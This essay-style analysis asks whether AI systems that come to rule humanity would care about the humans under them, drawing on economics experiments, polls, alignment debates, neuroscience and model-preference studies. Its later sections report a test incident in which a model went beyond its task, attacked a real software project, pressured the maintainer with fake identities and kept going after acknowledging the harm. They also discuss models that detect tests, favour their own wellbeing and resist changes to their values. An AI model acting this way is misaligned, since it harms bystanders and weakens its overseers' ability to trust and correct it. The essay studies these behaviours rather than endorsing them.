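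Giving in dictator games depends heavily on the options available, so it would be a mistake to take it literally as concern for the stranger. In the basic version of John List's 2007 experiment, 71% of dictators gave something. When other dictators could also take a dollar from the stranger, only 35% gave anything, and when they could take up to five dollars, 10% did. A stable concern for the stranger shouldn't disappear because of an option that nobody has to use. More likely, many dictators gave because keeping everything was the meanest thing they could do, and once they could take the stranger's money, keeping their own looked decent enough. People who have complete power over others can nearly always take from them too, so the 10% may be closer to real life than the 71%.

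How much people give also depends on who receives it. In a 1996 experiment by Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman, average gifts rose from about a tenth of the money to nearly a third when the recipient was the American Red Cross instead of an anonymous student. Humans under AI rule might benefit from this tendency if they were visibly in need, but probably not if they were merely unimportant.

Michel Handgraaf and colleagues published the most relevant experiment on power in 2008. One player proposed how to divide some money, and the other could reject the offer. In the ordinary version of this game, a rejection leaves both players with nothing, which gives the second player a good deal of power. Handgraaf and colleagues reduced that power in steps by making a rejection destroy less and less of the money. Offers fell as the second player got weaker, as one would expect if people are generous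 mainly out of caution. But when the second player had no power, offers rose again, because proposers stopped treating the situation as a negotiation and felt responsible for the other person. Recipients didn't expect this, and they preferred a little power to none, although they would have received more with none.

This is the most encouraging result in these experiments for humans under AI rule, at least while the people who might help them are human. If Handgraaf and colleagues are right, being slightly able to resist could be worse than being helpless. People may see a population that can still strike or sabotage a power station, but not win, as an opponent, while they may see a helpless population as more like a child.

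It would be unwise to rely on that, because the responsibility in the experiment lasted for one decision and required little sacrifice. When Romania's communist government fell in 1989, more than 100,000 children were living in state institutions. Many were cold, hungry and hardly ever held, even though they depended completely on staff and officials who had seen them every day for years. After foreign television crews filmed the institutions, families abroad adopted thousands of the children. These strangers' concern was real and did a lot of good, but it came only after they had seen the children and had some power to act. People in 2026 can't see humans living under AI rule in 2100.

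### Comfort without a say

Nearly all this evidence is about concern for people's welfare, meaning their money, health and survival, and not about whether they govern themselves. The two concerns are easy to confuse because they usually favor the same choices. They would favor different choices if Ibou, the boy born in Dakar in 2150, could either live very comfortably under AI successors or have half the income in a city run by its human residents. Somebody who cares only about his welfare would choose the comfortable life for him, while somebody who cares enough about self-rule would choose the city.

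People value deciding for themselves. In an experiment that Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz published in 2014, most participants gave up some expected money to keep control of a decision. But wanting control over one's own life is different from wanting strangers to have it. Fredric Jacobsson and two colleagues found in 2007 that altruism can be paternalistic. Their participants could give money, nicotine patches or both to smokers with diabetes, and more than 90% of what they gave was patches. Smokers given money could presumably have bought patches if they wanted them. The donors cared about the smokers' health but had little interest in what the smokers would have chosen.

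If people feel the same about future humans, they may be quite satisfied with AI successors that keep everyone healthy, no matter how little anyone gets to decide. Similarly, if a decision-maker wants Ibou to have a vote, and not just the things a vote might get him, the formula for V leaves out that wish unless self-rule is itself a benefit to Ibou.

Some people object to AI rule even on good terms. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz reports that many people joined him in rejecting a handover of the future to AI when they discussed what to do if somebody built a superintelligence that shared human aims. These people follow AI closely, so their views reveal little about the general public. Their objection is also ambiguous, because having a say in decisions helps protect people's welfare. People who can dismiss the energy ministry, for example, are less likely to freeze. Someone who cares only about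 Ibou's welfare may therefore still want humans in charge because they don't trust the promised comfort to last.

### What pollsters have asked

Polls about AI and the fate of humanity tend to be about extinction. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked 805 American adults how worried they were that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 55% were very or somewhat worried. That April, YouGov asked more than 20,000 Americans how concerned they were about AI causing the end of the human race on Earth, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. Respondents to either poll could have been worried about their own lives without considering people born later. YouGov's question also doesn't cover a future in which humans survive without power.

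Two polls about control over AI don't show how many people would accept a perfectly safe AI that no human controlled. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults, and 55% wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. They may have been thinking of a job application or a phone. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The first of those answers combined safety with control, so the poll can't separate support for one from support for the other.

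In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and included a question that mentions the loss of power. In one version, they asked how likely it was that humans would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%. That figure combines a future with no humans and a future with billions of them, and it measures what researchers expect, not what they would give up to prevent it.

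None of these surveys isolates concern for humans who survive but have lost power. To do that, a question would have to hold everything else fixed. A pollster could tell one group of respondents that people in 2100 will be healthy, safe and as rich as Norwegians are now, but that AI systems will make every important decision, and ask how large a tax they would pay today to keep those decisions in human hands. The pollster could tell a second group that AI systems will make the decisions and that people will be poor, and ask how much they would pay to make those people comfortable without giving them any more say. The first answer would measure concern for self-rule, and the second concern for welfare. Asking half of each group about people in general and the other half about their own grandchildren would show how much of each concern extends to strangers.

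## Whether the AI successors' concern could reach humans

If value depends on what the decision-makers at the time care about, Ibou in Dakar matters only to the extent that his AI rulers care about him. The example with 1,000 AI decision-makers assumed values for *a*, the weight each AI gave to a human's benefit, and *b*, the weight it gave to another AI's benefit.

There are some reasons to expect *a* to be above zero. Today's leading models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by people who care about each other, and companies then train them to have a chosen character, usually an honest and considerate one. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks current language models behave acceptably mainly because they imitate people. He doesn't expect this to last, because he thinks trial-and-error training, which rewards whatever gets results, will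 matter more and more, and later systems may not learn by imitation at all. He would rather build in something like the drives that make people compassionate. It also helps that sparing humans might take very few resources.

### How little kindness might be enough

Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who compared AIs to companies, based his case on how few resources it would take to keep humans alive. He thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he objects to the claim that AIs would care so little about humans that they would kill everyone just to use the atoms. He argues that people care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even creatures with no power at all. People kill cows for things they want, but not for arbitrarily trivial reasons, and Christiano thinks humanity would spend far more than a millionth of its resources on protecting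 whatever weak creatures exist.

He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources this way. Humans, the only highly intelligent species we know of, spend more than a millionth of theirs, so he found it odd to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind. He also argued that the messier an AI's wants are, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind.

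Yudkowsky answered that human kindness had many accidental causes, such as trading favours in small groups and using one's own feelings to predict other people's. Christiano thought that having many causes made kindness less surprising, since other minds would have accidental causes of their own. AIs, for example, learn by copying kind people, in a setting that rewards kindness to humans.

A trillionth of the Sun's output would supply about twenty times the energy humanity uses today. Leaving Earth its natural sunlight would take more, about half a billionth. Christiano's estimates are similar. At a trillionth, he accepts that an AI might store people's minds instead of keeping them alive, but at a billionth he doesn't think anyone has to die.

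However, an AI that gives human welfare a small weight will not necessarily give humans even a small share of its resources. Suppose it gives the benefit of all humans together a weight of one millionth. If it values each extra power station as much as the last, it will leave one to humans only if the station would benefit them over a million times as much as it would benefit the AI. If each doubling of its resources is worth the same to it, and the same is true for humans, it will give them about a millionth of everything, following the same rule as the dictators in the sharing game. Christiano defines kindness as the share an AI would actually spend, so his argument works only for AIs whose other wants have diminishing returns, or that give each of their many wants part of the budget.

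### Caring about the wrong thing

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI with a little care would probably direct it at the wrong thing. They compare this to the way many people want to preserve nature but, given enough power, would probably remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly alter them to suit its other preferences.

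Even an AI that wanted free people to get what they want could interpret this in many ways. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and mostly expect AIs not to pick up such a preference.

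Soares had made a similar point to Christiano. He doubted that even humans have the simple kindness Christiano described. If people met a young alien civilisation, he guessed, they would teach it about friendship instead of just giving it what it wanted. Christiano answered that ordinary people try something else when the person they are helping hates the help. He added that respecting another creature's wishes well enough not to kill it doesn't require a rare and exact form of caring. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep humans and warp them instead of killing them.

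Christiano seems right that survival is easier to achieve than a wonderful future. But the disagreement shows a gap in the formula for V, which multiplies an AI's concern by how much a human *actually* benefits, whereas a real AI would act on its own idea of the benefit. People do this too. For example, some donors gave smokers nicotine patches instead of money, but those donors at least shared the smokers' idea of health.

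Another participant in the exchange thought an AI that valued human-like beings would prefer improved versions to existing humans. Some human moral theories have the same problem. *Being nicer than Clippy* points out that a sufficiently powerful utilitarian would, in theory, turn people into something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives more reason for hope about minds unlike ours. Image-recognition systems make mistakes no human would make, yet they are reliable enough for many uses, even on pictures unlike their training images. Perhaps an AI with alien drives could likewise treat people well in new situations. The comparison is weaker for AI successors, because people may not be able to correct or replace them as they can a faulty image classifier.

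### Whether competition would wear kindness away

AIs that don't care about humans might displace those that do. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, made the best-known version of this argument when AI agents were far less capable than they are now. AI systems vary, developers copy the successful ones, and some designs spread faster than others, so natural selection can act on them as it does on animals. Hendrycks argued that it would favour selfish systems. An AI with the rule "don't break the law" has fewer options than one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law", so it will usually earn less for its owner. One careful company can't prevent this, because its competitors can sell the less scrupulous version. To resist this pressure, he proposed designing AIs' motives carefully and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

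Christiano thinks the pressure against very slight kindness is trivial, but whether he is right depends on how slight the kindness is and how many generations pass. Suppose kind AIs give up a fixed fraction of their growth in every generation, while selfish ones give up nothing. If the fraction is 1%, as in Millidge's calculation about human owners, the kind AIs fall to half their rivals' size after 69 generations. If it is a millionth, this takes about 693,000 generations. Hendrycks imagined that millions or even billions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime, and giving up a millionth over a billion generations would practically wipe out the kind AIs. Giving up a trillionth would leave them only about 0.1% smaller than their rivals after the same number of generations. The slightest kindness is therefore the most likely to survive, and it might still be enough to keep people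 alive.

In an online debate about whether selection would remove kindness, one commenter argued that an AI with foresight needn't lose anything by caring about humans, because it could do whatever competition required for as long as necessary and be kind later. Another expected selection to shape AIs' values mostly at first, while they were still short-sighted, so a small concern for humans would be more likely to survive if patient AIs arrived after only a few generations.

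The first commenter added that fierce enough competition among AIs could greatly increase the resources needed to be kind to humans. If AIs competing for energy heated the planet until the oceans boiled, humans would need enormous shelters, and an AI willing to devote only a billionth of its resources to them might not be able to build any. The calculations above assume that kindness always takes the same amount of resources, which may be too optimistic.

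### How people come to care about strangers

Byrnes has spent years working out how the brain produces compassion, because he wants to know what a programmer would have to write to produce something similar in a machine. He divides the brain into a part that learns and a part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that contains inborn instincts. The instinctive part produces rewards and punishments, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry, and the learning part develops desires for whatever tends to bring rewards.

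Suppose Marta hears that her friend Luis has broken his leg. Her brain represents this fact with a pattern of activity that formed during her own life, and nothing in the pattern itself identifies what it represents. Her genes can't have specified in advance that this pattern means a friend is in pain, so it is hard to see how the pattern could trigger an instinct.

Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes a solution. Marta is born with crude detectors for faces, voices and the way people move, and these trigger a signal that means roughly "another person". Her brain learns which thoughts tend to accompany the signal. Eventually, just thinking of Luis triggers it, much as someone afraid of spiders gets nervous when told one is behind them.

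When the signal comes on, Marta's brain stops attending to her own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second. Her idea of Luis's broken leg overlaps with her idea of breaking her own, so it produces a faint version of that pain. Because her brain isn't attending to her own feelings, the instinctive part can treat the pain as his. It then gives her a reward or punishment. If she likes Luis, his pain is unpleasant for her and his recovery is pleasant, and if she hates him, the reverse is true.

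Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and the learning and fairly confident about the echo, but he regards the final step as speculative. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he distinguishes the echo from ordinary empathy because the echo can also produce envy or pleasure at a rival's misfortune.

It is less obvious why Marta would care about people she will never meet. A learned desire normally fades if it stops predicting rewards. If she does something that hurts strangers abroad, she never sees their faces and nobody punishes her, so her brain should gradually learn that hurting distant strangers is fine.

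*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes an all-powerful being who offers Byrnes a series of deals. Byrnes would accept the first, which puts a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away to reach and prevents 100,000 people from catching HIV. By the tenth day, the being offers to vaporise a planet with billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out. Byrnes compares this to an AI whose training rewards only visible results. The AI breaks a small rule without getting caught, earns a reward, and learns to break bigger ones.

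He explains that the deal does have a downside for him, because the thought of the dying aliens is unpleasant. It stays unpleasant because, on his theory, the brain updates its model of other people mainly when real people are present. At other times, it uses the model without changing it. Marta therefore keeps the compassion she learned from people in front of her when she thinks about people who are absent.

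One reader objected that for most of history, people were untroubled by slaves suffering in front of them. Byrnes agreed, but said indifference doesn't need a special explanation. He doesn't care whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves, or about countless other things. A mind cares about something only if some process made it care. On this view, an AI could ignore humans without having anything wrong with it.

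Beren Millidge thinks empathy arises more easily. A mind that has learned to dislike its own pain may also react to someone else's because the two are similar. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes answers that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things, as when someone likes feta but dislikes tofu. If Millidge is right, AIs may develop some concern for humans almost automatically, though they would first need something resembling pain of their own.

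### What an AI would need to copy

An exact copy of the human mechanism might make AIs care about the wrong group. Marta's detectors respond to her own kind. If an AI's detectors did the same and it spent nearly all its time with other AIs, it could become very compassionate towards AIs and indifferent to people. In the weighting example, it would have a high *b* and an *a* near zero.

Byrnes therefore wants to choose the detectors deliberately. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he suggests that programmers could use existing software to recognise human faces and speech. The AI would also need an understanding of human emotions that the programmers could find and label inside it, and its reward would have to depend on those emotions. It would have to learn from real people and keep what it had learned when they were absent. Concern for both humans and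 AIs would require detectors that respond to both, and it is not obvious what should serve as an AI's face.

He would leave out the drives behind spite. But sympathy alone wouldn't make an AI safe, since one that wanted only to make people feel good might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. He thinks a second drive prevents this in humans by making us want others' approval. Over time, that desire turns into pride in things like being honest or respecting other people's wishes.

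However, approval may lose its influence over someone who can't get caught. Byrnes argues both sides. An AI that wanted admiration could rewire people to admire it, and humans with unchecked power often behave terribly. But people also take pride in things nobody will ever see, and some even try to live up to a fictional character. He concludes that decency can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AI's motives develop in a particular way.

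Even a mind capable of sympathy doesn't always feel it. *Social drives 1* (2025) notes that other people's suffering is unpleasant to us, which gives us a reason to stop noticing it. We can look away, decide the victim is an enemy or barely a person, treat them as unimportant, or persuade ourselves that they are doing fine. The last two would be especially easy with the humans in the opening case, because their choices don't matter and they are comfortable.

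The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* describes a different proposal, called Eigenism, in which AIs come to protect particular people because they share experiences and memories with them. This could work very well for someone with a lifelong AI companion. It would protect Ibou less if the AIs running Dakar had never met him, unless their concern spread from people they knew to strangers, as Marta's did.

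### What models say they would choose

Researchers have tried to measure how today's models weigh human interests. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as saving some number of people in one country or another from a terminal illness. They gave each outcome a score that fitted the answers, then fitted a curve for each group:

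value = *s* ln(N) + *t*

Here *N* is the number of people, *s* is how steeply value rises with that number, and *t* is the group's starting level. If two groups have the same *s* but their *t* values differ by 2.3 times *s*, ten lives in the group with the lower *t* are worth one in the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The curve often fitted very well. It implies that going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much value as going from a million to ten million, much as the imaginary ministers spent money in the British flood exercise.

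By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American ones. It also valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's, and other AIs' wellbeing above that of some humans. Taken literally, these valuations would be bad news for humans under AI rule.

The results seem to depend heavily on how the questions are worded, though. One reader reran part of the test on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which sometimes chose receiving $30 over a life being saved. Its explanation suggested that it was comparing two pieces of news, not deciding whether someone died. When the reader spelled out that taking the money meant the person would die, the model chose the life more than 99.9% of the time, and its preferences between nationalities became much weaker. The study's lead author replied that he couldn't reproduce the $30 answer and that the scores had been stable when his team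 reworded the questions. Another team found that GPT-4o valued lives equally across countries when it could give a neutral answer.

The apparent selfishness is doubtful for a similar reason. GPT-4o-mini may not have interpreted "you" on its own as referring to an AI, since it valued a year of healthy life for "you" far more than one for "you" described as an AI assistant.

*Speciesism in AI* (2025) gives a different reason for concern. The models it tested nearly always saved one human over several dogs or pigs, and did so more consistently than human adults. But when the choice was between a human and a chimpanzee with different mental abilities, nearly all the models favoured whichever was more capable. Favouring the more capable protects people when they are compared with pigs, but it could count heavily against them if AI successors reasoned the same way when comparing people with themselves.

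Newer results don't settle how models weigh humans against AIs. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* tests 2026 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, on which of two people they care about more, but it ranks only prominent people, companies and countries.

Models also look generous in games about sharing money. Qiaozhu Mei and three colleagues reported in 2024 that ChatGPT acted roughly as if it were maximising the average of its own payoff and its partner's, which corresponds to an *a* of 1. Gifts by human players in the dictator game implied an *a* of only about 0.4. But ChatGPT had no use for the money, which made it easy to share. In another 2024 study, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes found that cooperation among AI agents varied markedly between models. That is evidence about *b*, and cooperative AIs may be good or bad for humans depending on whether *a* rises too.

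### Whether stated concern predicts conduct

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest score more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the scores are meaningful, but it doesn't show how the models would act.

An accident in 2026 produced better evidence. That July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it ran such tests with internet access and with some safety filters turned off. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that after its first attempts failed, the model unsuccessfully attacked a real software project, using fake identities to pressure the person who maintained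 it.

Researchers then replayed the situation with changes, and AISI (2026) published the results in October. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks, as Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* also reports. When researchers asked whether an attack would do harm, the model often acknowledged that it would, then continued the attack. Its written reasoning often wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. A person who did this might be refusing to see the victim as real to avoid feeling sympathy, but nobody knows whether the model had any sympathy.

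The result comes from one model in one kind of task, so it doesn't mean that AIs in general are indifferent to people. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less, which is encouraging, but they also wrote more often that they were in a test. They may have become more considerate or better at detecting when they are being tested.

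### Kindness while humans are in charge

People currently decide which models to train further, sell or shut down, so a model has good reason to be kind whether or not it cares about anyone. An AI that cares about people and one that only wants their approval will act alike whenever kindness earns approval, so we can't distinguish them by observing more of these cases. Byrnes suspects that training more easily teaches an AI to want approval, because people react immediately to how honest it seems but may never find out whether it is honest.

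An AI that harms a stranger while humans can still punish it is unlikely to become gentler when they can't, so the attacks by Mythos 5 are better evidence of how AIs would treat humans under their rule than many pleasant conversations are. Even so, the systems that eventually rule may be quite different from today's, and concern for others that holds in familiar situations may not extend to new ones.

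Better evidence would come from cases where kindness interferes with an AI's task, nobody appears to be watching, and the people affected can't retaliate. Researchers could reduce those people's power in steps, as Handgraaf and colleagues did with human players, and see whether the AI treated them worse. They could also replace the people with other AIs, keeping kindness equally disruptive to the task, to compare *a* with *b* directly.

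Researchers learn little from such tests if the AI recognises them, so they also need to study its internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues found that they could partly predict a model's preferences from this activity. Researchers could next look for the activity that represents harm to a person, strengthen or weaken it, and check whether the AI's behaviour changes as expected if its concern is real.

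Whether the concern lasts would also matter. Researchers could give an AI more training that rewards only results, or let it help train its replacement, and then repeat the tests on both systems. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values. That resistance could protect humans long after they had lost control if the AI really cared about people, but if it had only learned to seem caring, the resistance would make the mistake harder to correct while humans still had the power to do so.
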